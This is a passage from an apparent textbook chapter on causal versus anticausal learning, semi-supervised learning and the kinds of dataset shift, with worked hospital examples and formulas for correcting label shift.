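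The philosopher Daniel Hausman had argued that a complete cause includes helping conditions, and that two effects rarely share all of them. On this view, the bolts could be the rack's own cause. Cartwright answers that the bolts are part of what makes the object this kind of toaster. Even if they counted as causes, she sees no reason to expect them to vary independently of the other parts. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) conceded that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their earlier argument. They restated the argument but remained unconvinced by some of her criticisms.

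Cartwright's toaster is a counterexample to a stronger claim than stable prediction requires. In her paper, she sets aside the kind of modularity closest to the premise above, which says that a similar system could exist with one law replaced, although she sees no grounds for assuming that it always could. Stable prediction requires only that P(Y | PA) stay the same under the changes that actually occur between domains. Whether it does depends on the particular system, such as a hospital or a toaster, and Cartwright herself asks for evidence about the particular case.

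Cartwright discusses a harder case, class sizes, in later work on evidence for policy. In the late 1980s, an experiment in Tennessee randomly assigned young pupils to classes of 13 to 17 or of 22 to 25, and the pupils in small classes did better on tests. From 1996, California cut early-grade classes across the state from about 30 pupils to 20 or fewer, and evaluators found little gain they could attribute to the change. California had to hire thousands of new teachers at once, many of them not fully qualified, and schools turned other rooms into classrooms.

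A defender can reply that class size is only one parent of test scores. Perhaps P(score | class size, teachers, space) was the same in both states, and California's policy changed all three parents. This explanation is plausible and saves the principle, but a model that had learned P(score | class size) in Tennessee would still have been wrong in California, and nobody could have told from the Tennessee results alone what would go wrong. The altitude example has a similar limitation, since Austria and Switzerland lie at nearly the same latitude and a station at the same height in northern Norway would be colder. If defenders can always blame a missing parent, no failed prediction will count against the principle.

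Sparse mechanism shift limits how many mechanisms change but not which ones, so it doesn't close this gap. Two mechanisms differ between hospitals A and B, and one of them produces the disease, so smoking is an unstable feature there.

Independence can also fail when a mechanism adapts to its inputs. Schölkopf and colleagues find independence plausible for natural mechanisms that work the same way whatever their inputs. Their example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin copies of genes. The basic splicing mechanism may be the same in species with different genomes. But evolution also fits the parts of an organism to one another, and some organisms compensate when a gene stops working. Engineers do such fitting deliberately, as in Schölkopf's example of a virtual-reality headset that adjusts the picture as the wearer's head moves. People adapt too, and a district with many smokers may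 pay for better lung care, so that smoking does less harm where it is more common. P(disease | smoking) then depends on P(smoking).

Janzing and Schölkopf's argument about the source and the machine suggests one reply, that a match between a mechanism and its inputs is evidence of a causal link. Here the link runs through the district's health budget, so a model that includes the budget may have independent mechanisms again. Another reply defines the causal factorization as the one in which each elementary action changes a single factor. No example could then refute the principle, but it would remain an open question whether a particular system has such a factorization.

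Schölkopf and colleagues point out that even if P(Y | PA) stays the same, a model trained on limited data may favour a simple function that fits well only where the training inputs were common. For example, a straight line fitted to data from weather stations between 200 and 800 metres may be inaccurate at 3,000 metres, even though the physics is the same.

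## Predicting effects from causes and causes from effects

In the terms of Schölkopf and colleagues, predicting lung disease from smoking is causal learning, and predicting it from a shadow on an X-ray is anticausal learning. Their argument covers the simplest setting, with one cause, one effect and no hidden confounder. They assume that the mechanism is independent of the cause's distribution.

In causal learning, P(Y|X) is the mechanism. A change in P(X) is no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X), so the result is a covariate shift and the old predictor stays correct. In anticausal learning the mechanism is P(X|Y), and the predictor has to come from Bayes' rule:

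P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y) / P(X)

Because P(Y) appears on the right, P(Y|X) generally changes whenever P(Y) does, even if the mechanism stays the same. That is why a shadow means a 77% chance of disease at hospital A and 30% at hospital B. For anticausal problems, Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend estimating P(X|Y) first and deriving P(Y|X) from it. (Correcting for a changed P(Y) is the subject of a later section.)

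### A straight line and its bent inverse

Their illustration is X = Y + noise, where Y and the noise are independent and uniformly distributed. Suppose Y is the true temperature, spread evenly between 0 and 10 degrees, and X is the reading of a thermometer whose error is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average reading at a given temperature is a straight line:

E(X | Y = y) = y

In the other direction, a reading of x means that the temperature lies between x − 1 and x + 1, and also between 0 and 10. All temperatures that meet both conditions are equally likely, so the best estimate is the midpoint of the range that remains:

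- E(Y | X = x) = (x + 1)/2 for readings from −1 to 1
- E(Y | X = x) = x for readings from 1 to 9
- E(Y | X = x) = (x + 9)/2 for readings from 9 to 11

For example, a reading of 10.5 means a temperature between 9.5 and 10, and the best estimate is 9.75. The position of the upper bend depends on the climate as well as the thermometer. Where temperatures range only from 0 to 5, the bend moves from 9 to 4, and the best estimate for a reading of 5 falls from 5 degrees to 4.5. The average reading at each temperature is the same in both climates.

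### Why unlabelled data should help in only one direction

A hospital may have thousands of X-rays but confirmed diagnoses for only a few hundred. Semi-supervised learning uses all the X-rays, and the unlabelled ones improve the estimate of P(X), the distribution of the images. This helps predict the diagnosis Y only if P(X) contains information about P(Y|X).

In causal learning it should contain none. A perfect histogram of how many years people have smoked does not tell anyone how much each year raises the risk of disease. In anticausal learning, on the other hand,

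P(X) = Σ_y P(y) · P(X|y)

The inputs are a mixture with one component per label, and Bayes' rule uses exactly these components and their proportions to predict the label. If a blood test gives values around 4 in healthy people and around 8 in sick people, a histogram of unlabelled results has two humps. A few labelled patients are enough to identify which hump is the sick group, and the boundary between the groups lies in the dip. Two common assumptions in semi-supervised learning describe this situation: points in the same cluster share a label, and the boundary between classes runs through a region with few points.

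Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that unlabelled inputs are pointless in causal learning but may help in anticausal learning. An earlier working paper, *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2011), called the assumption needed for the anticausal case "unclear".

Extra values of Y without matching inputs can sometimes help, even in causal learning. If Y is a function of X plus independent noise, the distribution of Y combines the function's output and the noise, and it is sometimes possible to separate the two.

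### The evidence from earlier studies

Schölkopf and colleagues took their experimental results from three published comparisons of semi-supervised and ordinary training, and sorted the datasets by causal direction. A dataset counted as anticausal or confounded if at least one feature was an effect of the label or shared a hidden common cause with it. It counted as causal if some features were causes of the label and none were effects of it or confounded with it, at least in the main dependence. They classed the remaining datasets as unclear.

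The first comparison came from a 2006 book on semi-supervised learning that Schölkopf co-edited. It tested 11 methods on eight datasets, with 100 labelled examples. Unlabelled data helped on most of the anticausal or confounded datasets and made no significant difference on the only causal one. But the semi-supervised methods were not extensions of the supervised ones, so other differences between the algorithms could have affected the results.

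A 2010 study by Guo, Niu and Zhang allowed a cleaner comparison because it used self-training, in which a classifier labels new examples and then trains on them. Without unlabelled data, this method reduces to the ordinary classifier. Across 26 datasets and six classifiers, self-training reduced errors on several anticausal or confounded datasets, but not significantly on the three causal ones.

In the third study, Brefeld and colleagues predicted numbers rather than classes on 31 datasets. Before their analysis, Schölkopf and colleagues judged seven of these to be anticausal and nine causal. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) and usually made little difference on the causal ones (p = 0.6523).

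The pattern fits the prediction, but it rests on 13 causal datasets in total and on sorting that the researchers call subjective. With seven datasets, 0.0156 is the lowest p-value a two-sided test of this kind can produce. A non-significant result on nine datasets does not show that the effect there is zero.

### Tests on language tasks

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) extends the test to text. It treats a variable as the cause if it came first and someone produced the other variable from it. Summarization is causal learning, because people write summaries of existing articles. Identifying an author's characteristics from a text is anticausal. Question answering can be either. In the SQuAD dataset, annotators wrote questions to fit a passage, whereas in Natural Questions, people's search queries came first and the answers followed.

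Their first experiment measured description length, a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. They assembled six sets of translated sentences with known original languages. In five of the six, describing the original and then the translation given the original took fewer bits than the reverse. For example, English texts translated into Spanish took 2,080 kilobits starting with the original and 2,427 starting with the translation. The exception was French translated into English, which took 759 kilobits starting with the original and 703 starting with the translation. Between English and French, starting with English took fewer bits whichever language was the original, so something other than causal direction must also matter.

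They then set the causal direction themselves. They encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, a cipher that is its own inverse, and added random errors to only one side of each pair, which made that side the effect. Unlabelled data raised the score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct text, by 38 points in both anticausal tasks and by 1.8 and 4.1 points in the causal ones. The design may exaggerate the contrast, because the extra training consisted of reconstructing corrupted sentences, and the anticausal tasks also require undoing corruption.

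Jin and colleagues collected published results on the gains from semi-supervised learning and from domain adaptation, which here means adjusting a model with a few labelled examples from the new domain.

| | Causal tasks | Anticausal tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain from unlabelled data | +0.04 (55 cases) | +1.70 (50 cases) | 0.011 |
| Mean gain from domain adaptation | +5.18 (22 cases) | +1.26 (11 cases) | 0.023 |

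Both differences are in the predicted direction. The result for unlabelled data is more convincing than the one for adaptation. If P(Y|X) stays the same in causal learning, a model should need little adaptation, so it is not obvious that adapting it should bring a large gain.

The tasks differ in their outputs as well as in causal direction. Many of the causal ones, such as parsing and summarization, have complicated outputs, while the typical anticausal ones assign a text to one of a few classes. Jin and colleagues warn that selective publication and unequal research effort could also have amplified the differences in reported results.

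### Features of both kinds

Medical records usually contain causes and effects of a disease together. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write X_C for the causes, such as age and smoking, and X_E for the effects, such as symptoms and test results. The causes may also influence the effects directly. The joint distribution is the product of three factors: P(X_C) for the causes, P(Y | X_C) for the disease, and P(X_E | Y, X_C) for the effects. By Bayes' rule, the prediction for a patient is

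P(y | x_C, x_E) = P(y | x_C) · P(x_E | y, x_C) / Σ_y′ P(y′ | x_C) · P(x_E | y′, x_C)

P(X_C) no longer appears, so knowing how common each risk factor is does not help. Unlabelled data is useful for estimating the denominator, P(X_E | X_C), which describes how symptoms vary among people with the same risk factors. In the extreme case where X_E is a slightly noisy copy of Y, unlabelled records are almost as good as labelled ones.

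Under the conditional cluster assumption, points share a label if they belong to the same cluster of X_E given X_C. In one example, a different straight line relates the effect to the cause in each class. The points (−4, −2) and (4, 2) are far apart, but both lie on the line x_E = x_C/2, so they belong to the same class. A method that groups nearby points would separate the points on the left from those on the right and mislabel almost half of them.

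Von Kügelgen and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm. It fits a curve from causes to effects for each class, labels the unlabelled point closest to either curve, refits, and repeats. With 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled patients, its accuracy was 65.9% on diabetes data and 71.9% on heart disease data, compared with 62.6% and 52.6% for ordinary logistic regression. It was the only method they tested that beat this baseline on all five datasets, three of which were synthetic. But a standard semi-supervised method that does not use causal roles did better on the heart disease data, with 74.6%.

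The unlabelled patients can come from another population. In *Semi-Generative Modelling*, von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019) consider a region where people have different risk factors but the disease develops and produces symptoms in the same way. P(Y | X_C, X_E) is then the same in both regions, so the new region's unlabelled records can improve the estimate. This fails if the regions also measure symptoms differently.

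### Qualifications from later theory

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, derived how quickly the excess risk shrinks, meaning the expected loss beyond that of the best possible predictor. With m labelled and n unlabelled examples from the same distribution, k possible inputs and k′ classes, it is of the order of

- k/m in causal learning
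- (k′ + 1)/(m + n) in anticausal learning

With 100 labelled and 9,900 unlabelled examples, the denominator is 100 in the causal rate and 10,000 in the anticausal rate. The anticausal rate assumes that the form of the distributions is known and that their parameters are identifiable from P(X), at least once it is known which component has which label.

The clinic's X-ray shadow does not meet this condition. At hospital A, unlabelled images show only that 31% of patients have a shadow. That fits the true figures, in which 30% of patients are ill and shadows appear in 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. It also fits a hospital where half the patients are ill and shadows appear in 50% of the sick and 12% of the healthy. Unlabelled data can help in anticausal learning, but only if the features are rich enough.

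In causal learning, where a model predicts effects from causes, unlabelled data cannot help it learn P(Y|X) but can still improve its predictions in other ways. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that risk, or expected loss, is an average over P(X), so knowing P(X) helps identify where accuracy matters most. Suppose the chance of disease rises along a curve as people smoke for longer, and the model can only fit a straight line. If unlabelled records show that most patients have smoked for less than ten years, the line should fit best in that range. Castro and colleagues add that unlabelled data can make an imperfect model less sensitive to which labelled examples it was trained on.

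A hidden confounder can also link P(X) and P(Y|X) because it influences both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise treating confounded causes as potentially informative, much like effects.

Training on huge amounts of unlabelled text makes modern language models better at summarization, a causal task. This isn't a clear counterexample, because the text contains summaries as well as articles, so it supplies outputs as well as inputs. Jin and colleagues excluded methods that use extra outputs from their study. They also suggest that grammar and meaning shared by the input and output texts may act as confounders.

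### Deciding which variable is the cause

Researchers disagree about the causal direction even for handwritten digits. Schölkopf and colleagues take the label to be the digit the writer intended, which makes recognition anticausal. A character in the dialogue by Arjovsky and colleagues objects that the labels are human annotations, so most supervised learning is causal and P(Y|X) is often stable. That would help explain why empirical risk minimization works so well. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes both views and separates how an image is produced from how a person labels it.

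The disagreement arises because "label" can refer to either the intention or the annotation in the chain intention → image → annotation. Suppose one in a hundred 1s and one in a hundred 7s come out as the same ambiguous stroke. If people write the two digits equally often, half of these strokes are meant as 7s. On forms where 7s are nine times as common as 1s, 90% of them are meant as 7s. An annotator who sees only the stroke has no reason to label it differently in the two cases. The distinction hardly matters for a clearly written 7, because nearly every such image is meant as a 7 at either base rate.

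Unlabelled images could still help a model predict the annotations. People learn to read from the same kind of handwriting that they later label, so the boundaries they draw probably fall in the gaps between clusters. In that case, the annotator's mechanism is not independent of P(X), even though the image causes the label.

Castro and colleagues suggest a practical test, which is to ask whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. It could change a dermatologist's verdict on the photograph, just as editing a brain scan could change the tumour outline a radiologist draws on it, so predicting these labels is causal. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may have relied on blood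 tests as well as the image.

Product reviews are ambiguous in another way. Jin and colleagues class them as anticausal, reasoning that an opinion leads someone to write the review. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu and Jin, 2023) distinguishes three processes. A customer may choose a rating and then justify it, or describe the experience and then weigh it up to choose a rating. In the third process, an annotator reads the finished review and infers what the customer felt.

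Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to separate the two kinds of customer. They relied on a finding from psychology that quick judgements of an experience depend mostly on its most intense moment and its end. If the star rating was closer to the average sentiment of all the review's sentences, they classified the review as the cause of the rating. If it was closer to the average sentiment of the most extreme sentence and the last one, they classified the rating as the cause of the review. By this rule, the review caused the rating for 56% of reviews on Yelp, 54% on Amazon and 39% in a set of app reviews.

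The researchers did not ask customers whether they had decided on the rating before writing the review, and the rule assigns every review to one of the two groups, so even random variation would produce some split. They also gave language models prompts that described one order or the other, and tested them on 1,000 Yelp reviews. For reviews in the rating-first group, the matching prompt raised GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy out of 100, from 72.5 to 76.8. For the other group, the score was 54.2 with the matching prompt and 58.6 with the mismatched one, so the results only weakly support the sorting.

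If a dataset mixes causal and anticausal examples, neither P(Y|X) nor P(X|Y) is a single mechanism, and both can change when the mix changes. Jin and colleagues recommend recording the direction of each example when collecting the data. They also suggest inferring an unknown direction from whether unlabelled data improve performance, but this is unreliable for a single task because the gains they report vary widely. The standard deviation was 4.2 points in causal tasks and 2.1 in anticausal ones, so a gain of one point could easily occur in either. A developer who does not know the direction can still try unlabelled data and check the result on held-out labelled examples. Castro and colleagues caution that unlabelled data can make a classifier worse if class proportions differ between the labelled and unlabelled sets.

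### Inferring causes in unfamiliar conditions

Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, consider inputs outside the range of the training data. They expect natural mechanisms to be continuous and to work the same way everywhere, so a model that has learned one might remain accurate on such inputs. They see no such reason for optimism about a mechanism's inverse, which can be unstable even when the mechanism is simple. For instance, if an effect is the cube of its cause, measuring the effect as 0.001 instead of 0 changes the inferred cause from 0 to 0.1, an error 100 times as large.

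Anticausal learning still often works well. Some mappings from effect to cause are easy to learn, and a flexible model can learn a complicated one given enough data from an unchanging distribution. Many tasks also require predicting only a coarse property of the cause, such as which digit a writer intended.

For unfamiliar conditions, Kilbertus and colleagues propose running a causal model forwards. For example, a graphics program could classify a picture of a cat by rendering objects from every angle until one matched. With an exact, deterministic model and a finite list of possible causes, this search always finds a cause that fits if one exists. Their claim that it also "cannot be fooled" requires an extra assumption, because the search may return the wrong digit if a 1 and a 7 can produce the same stroke.

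Trying every possible cause is usually far too slow, so Kilbertus and colleagues suggest using an ordinary anticausal model to propose candidates and the causal model to check them. They report no experiments, but cite cases where researchers already work this way. Physicists, for example, estimate the masses and spins of merging black holes by simulating the gravitational waves for hundreds of thousands of possible values and comparing them with the recorded signal. Using this approach for image recognition would first require learning a reliable causal model, which Kilbertus and colleagues count among the main obstacles.

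## Kinds of dataset shift as changes to a causal model

The right response to a shift depends on which part of the causal model has changed. The computer scientist Amos Storkey sorted shifts into six kinds and drew a graphical model for each in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. The clinic example can illustrate all six.

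### Storkey's six kinds

In *simple covariate shift*, the features cause the label and only P(X) changes, for example when more of hospital A's patients take up smoking. A model that predicts the disease from smoking needs no change if it already estimated the risks for smokers and non-smokers correctly.

*Prior probability shift*, or label shift, is the anticausal counterpart: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays fixed. The model needs the new base rate, which enters through Bayes' rule:

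new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

A shadow at hospital A means odds of 24 to 7 that the patient is ill. The prior odds, before anyone looks at the image, are 3 to 7 at A and 1 to 19 at B. The corrected odds for B are 8 to 19, which is the 30% chance found earlier. (This assumes that someone knows B's disease rate; estimating it from unlabelled images is a separate problem.)

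*Sample selection bias* leaves the population's mechanisms alone. Let S equal 1 for patients who enter the training data. The model then learns from P(X, Y | S=1), although people will use it on P(X, Y). What stays fixed depends on the arrows into S:

- If selection depends only on the features, P(Y|X) is the same in the sample and the population. Weighting each training example by 1/P(S=1 | X) makes the sample resemble the population.
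- If it depends only on the label, P(X|Y) is the same and the odds correction applies.
- If it depends on both, neither is safe, and a correction needs a model of the selection itself.

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of credit scoring. A lender learns whether applicants default only if it approved them, but it keeps everyone's application forms, so it can estimate each applicant's chance of approval. Weighting still can't help with applicants the lender always rejects, because there are no examples with known outcomes to weight.

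With *imbalanced data*, the developer deliberately selects training cases by label. Only 50 of hospital B's 1,000 patients are ill, so a developer might train on those 50 and on 50 of the 950 healthy ones. In this balanced set, a patient with a shadow has an 89% chance of disease. Because the developer knows that only 1 in 19 healthy patients was kept, multiplying the odds of disease by 1/19 brings the estimate back to 30%.

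*Domain shift*, in Storkey's narrow sense, is a change in measurement. The state of the lungs and its relation to the disease are the same, but a new scanner records that state differently. The remedy is to convert the new readings to the old scale, which requires no new diagnoses if the conversion is known.

*Source component shift* occurs when the data come from several sources and their proportions change. In the clinic the sources are the hospitals, so P(H) changes while P(X, Y | H) stays fixed. If the records include the hospital, a developer can fit one model per hospital or reweight the two groups. Otherwise, the shift is much harder to handle.

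### Concept shift and hidden confounders

Storkey's list does not include concept shift. In causal learning, a change in P(Y|X) can mean that the mechanism generating the label changed, as when smokers have a 50% risk at hospital A and a 17% risk at hospital B. Reweighting the old data cannot correct for this. The developer needs labels from the new hospital or a record of whatever explains the difference, such as local dust levels. In anticausal learning, P(Y|X) also changes as a by-product of label shift, and in that case the odds correction is enough.

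Hidden-confounder shift is a change in the distribution of an unmeasured common cause U of the features and the label, while the mechanisms downstream of U stay the same. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, compare three graphs. If U affects the label only through the features (U → X → Y), a change in P(U) produces covariate shift. If it affects the features only through the label (U → Y → X), the result is label shift. If it affects both directly, the distribution in domain d is

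P_d(x, y) = Σ_u P_d(u) · P(x | u) · P(y | x, u)

and new weights P_d(u) can change everything that the developer observes. Suppose the hospital is missing from the records and the scanner mark is the only feature. The training pool draws half its patients from hospital A, and the population in which the model is used draws a tenth.

| | Half from A | A tenth from A |
|---|---|---|
| P(mark) | 50% | 18% |
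| P(disease) | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| P(mark given disease) | 79% | 42% |
| P(disease given mark) | 27.5% | 17.5% |

All four quantities change, although neither hospital has changed its scanners and patients at each fall ill as often as before. A developer who assumes covariate shift will wrongly keep the old estimate of 27.5% for patients with a mark. One who assumes label shift will apply the odds correction and get 12.7%, which is also wrong. The developer could detect the label shift mistake from unlabelled images, because under label shift the share of images with a mark would have to lie between 44% and 79%, the shares among healthy and ill patients in the pool. Covariate shift allows any share, so unlabelled images would not reveal that mistake.

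P(X, Y | U) does stay fixed, so measuring U, or something that tracks it, makes the problem tractable again. Reddy and colleagues simulated a case in which Y rises with X inside every domain, but domains with higher X have lower Y overall. A regression on the pooled data concluded that Y falls as X rises, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Methods designed for unfamiliar domains, including the invariant risk minimization of Arjovsky and colleagues, behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of X for each domain recovered the right direction, and adding a feature informative about U improved the predictions further. (Whether hidden confounding also explains the results of well-known benchmarks is a later question.)

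### The same shifts under other names

Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their survey because researchers used terms for dataset shift inconsistently. They found at least six names for dataset shift in general, and one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), which the usual definition holds fixed. They define covariate shift only for problems where X causes Y, and prior probability shift only for problems where Y causes X.

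Castro and colleagues renamed the shifts for medical imaging and added a variable Z for the patient's actual anatomy, which the image X records imperfectly.

| What changes | Storkey | Moreno-Torres and colleagues | Castro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X), where X causes Y | Simple covariate shift | Covariate shift | Population shift |
| P(Y), where Y causes X | Prior probability shift | Prior probability shift | Prevalence shift |
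| P(Y given X), where X causes Y | – | Concept shift | Annotation shift |
| P(X given Y), where Y causes X | – | Concept shift | Manifestation shift |
| How instruments record X | Domain shift | – | Acquisition shift |
| The mix of sources | Source component shift | – | – |
| Which cases enter the data | Sample selection bias, imbalanced data | A cause of shift, not a kind | Separate from dataset shift |

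The correspondence is rough. For example, population shift is strictly a change in P(Z). The anatomy variable is useful because P(X|Y) can change for two quite different reasons. Where the image depends on the disease only through the anatomy,

P(x | y) = Σ_z P(x | z) · P(z | y)

A new scanner changes P(x|z), and technicians can often compensate by aligning the images and standardizing their brightness. If the disease itself takes a different form in the new population, P(z|y) changes, and Castro and colleagues see no way to correct for this without strong assumptions about how it changes. In annotation shift, two centres grade the same image differently, and people may have to relabel part of the data.

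Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift so that the cause's distribution stays fixed, which leaves out cases where both factors change. They mention these cases only for completeness, because they consider them rarer and, at the time of writing, "impossible to solve". Hidden-confounder shift is one of these cases, and it does not seem rare, since it requires only one unrecorded variable that differs between places.

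### When covariate shift needs a correction

Storkey argues that covariate shift does not harm a model that describes P(Y|X) correctly, because the model is right for every value of X, however common each value becomes. If the model class cannot express the true relation, however, the best model in the class depends on the distribution of X.

Suppose a lung-damage score equals the square of the number of decades a person has smoked, so that 0, 1 and 2 decades give scores of 0, 1 and 4. These groups make up 45%, 45% and 10% of patients in the training population, and 10%, 45% and 45% in the new population. A straight line fitted to the training data predicts 3.05 for people who have smoked for two decades. Weighting each training patient by P_new(x)/P_train(x) makes the line fit best for the groups that are most common in the new population, and raises this prediction to 3.79. The mean squared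 error in the new population falls from 0.49 to 0.19, but the prediction for non-smokers gets worse. A model with a separate estimate for each group would converge on 0, 1 and 4 with or without the weights.

Weighting also magnifies chance errors in the scores of the few long-term smokers in the training data, because each of these patients now counts 4.5 times. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 patients weighted this way carry about as much information as 400 unweighted ones. In another chapter of the same book, Takafumi Kanamori and Hidetoshi Shimodaira show that weighting removes the bias of a misspecified model as the sample grows, but tends to increase the variance in finite samples. They provide a criterion for balancing bias against variance.

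Even a correct model can have a different average error in the new population than in the old one if some patients are harder to predict than others. A developer who wants to estimate the new error from old data therefore has to weight the test cases too. None of this works for values of X that never occur in the training data.

### One change, three explanations

A developer who has only unlabelled data from a new hospital can see that P(X) has changed but not why. Suppose a model trained at hospital A predicts illness from the shadow alone. At A, 31% of images show a shadow, and a patient whose image shows a shadow has a 77% chance of being ill. At the new hospital, 45% of images show a shadow. At least three explanations fit this figure exactly.

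| Explanation | Chance of disease given a shadow | Correction to the old 77% |
|---|---|---|
| Half the patients are ill, rather than 30% | 89% | Raise it |
| Staff submit every image with a shadow but only 55% of the others | 77% | None |
| A new scanner shows shadows in 30% of healthy patients, rather than 10% | 53% | Lower it |

Correcting for label shift raises the estimate to 89%, which makes it less accurate if the scanner is the real cause. More unlabelled images won't help identify the cause, because every explanation predicts the same 45%. Confirmed diagnoses for a few dozen patients with shadows would probably distinguish the first explanation from the last, and asking the radiology department might too.

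### Splitting a loss of accuracy into parts

With some labelled data from the new domain, a developer can estimate how much of a loss of accuracy comes from each source. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide it between P(X) and P(Y|X). Let R_P(x) be the model's expected loss for people with features x in the training domain P, and R_Q(x) the same in the new domain Q. The two can be compared only for kinds of people who occur in both, so the method defines a shared distribution S that is dense where P and Q both are:

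s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The change in average loss is then the sum of three terms:

- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the effect of moving towards people who are common in both domains
- E_S[R_Q − R_P], the effect of the change in P(Y|X) for those people
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the effect of moving on to people who are rare or absent in the training data

To estimate s(x), they train a second classifier to predict which domain a person comes from. They give the most weight to people whose domain it cannot predict confidently.

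Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data, using a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict who has a job. A model trained in West Virginia without education data was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in P(Y|X), and adding education raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%. They had left education out on purpose, so this test checked the method against a known answer.

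In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under. The method attributed the loss of accuracy to the shift in P(X), and reweighting raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. The model was a random forest, which is flexible, so the 11-point gain suggests that Storkey's condition for ignoring covariate shift is hard to meet with limited data. When the training data contained nobody over 25, reweighting could not make up for the missing ages, but collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

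The method can also help explain why a remedy fails. Domain-adversarial training makes a network's internal features similar in the old and new domains. On satellite images from different years, it reduced the loss due to shifted features, as intended. But the relation between those features and the label became less stable, and the network did no better than one trained normally.

### Which kinds occur in tabular data

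Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this split to five datasets from the US census and from traffic records. They report 169 pairs of domains in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of the pairs, more than half of the loss came from P(Y|X) (their introduction puts the figure at 80%). They also selected seven pairs to show a range of patterns:

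| Prediction task | Training → new domain | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share from P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi ride | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
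| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017, New York | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

They created the last pair by resampling people by age, because changes in P(X) dominated only those natural shifts that occurred over time. The likely reason is missing variables, since few columns in a census table describe the local economy. A photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so the percentages should not be applied to images. Even among tables, they cover only economic and traffic data.

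In the income task, one missing variable was English proficiency. The change in P(Y|X) between California and Puerto Rico was largest for college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education, so Liu and colleagues suspected that language was a factor. Adding each person's English proficiency raised accuracy in Puerto Rico from 71.8% to 79.7% but made no significant difference in South Dakota.

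The August 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), expands the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs of domains and 45 methods. Changes in P(Y|X) are still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed to be robust to shift did no better than ordinary ones. Performance depended more on the model class and tuning than on the settings that define how large a shift a robust method guards against.

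A model's average performance can hide a subgroup for whom it has become much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for subgroups with an unacceptable loss, then tests whether a shift in a few specific variables explains it.

Attributing a large share of a performance drop to P(Y|X) does not prove that the label's mechanism changed. For example, a model trained on shadows at hospital B calls everyone healthy, because so few patients there are ill that this is its most accurate policy. Its error rate is 5% at B and 30% at A. In the two-variable model of disease and shadow, only the disease rate differs between the hospitals, yet the method of Cai and colleagues attributes 15.5 of the 25 percentage points of added error to P(Y|X). They allow other variables to replace X, and when the label replaces it, the method assigns all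 25 points to P(Y). Some of the P(Y|X) shifts in the census data could likewise be label shifts, or changes in a hidden confounder.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, instead split the loss in performance by causal mechanism. They treat the mechanisms as players in a cooperative game. A mechanism's share is the change in performance from switching it to its new version, averaged over all the orders in which the mechanisms could be switched. For the model from hospital B, this method would again attribute all 25 points to the disease rate, but only if the developer already knows that the disease causes the shadow.

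## Estimating and correcting label shift

Under label shift, a developer who knows how common each class is in the new domain can correct a classifier without retraining it. The developer usually has to estimate those frequencies from unlabelled data first. Both steps assume that P(X|Y) is the same in both domains, which is most plausible in anticausal problems such as diagnosis.

### Correcting the probabilities

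Let p stand for probabilities in the training domain and q for probabilities in the new one. Bayes' rule in the new domain gives

q(y|x) = p(x|y) · q(y) / q(x)

with p(x|y) in place of q(x|y) because the two are equal. It would be hard to model p(x|y) for images, but there is no need to. Bayes' rule in the training domain gives p(x|y) = p(y|x) · p(x) / p(y), and p(y|x) is what the classifier already estimates. After this substitution, the factor p(x)/q(x) is the same for every class, so rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes it:

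q(y|x) = w(y) · p(y|x) / Σ_y′ w(y′) · p(y′|x), where w(y) = q(y) / p(y)

The weight w(y) is the new frequency of class y divided by its old frequency. With two classes, the formula reduces to the odds correction used earlier for hospital B.

Sometimes an outside source can supply the new class frequencies. The workflow in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) recalibrates medical classifiers using an estimate of how common each condition will be at the new hospital, without labelled images from there.

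### Black-box shift estimation

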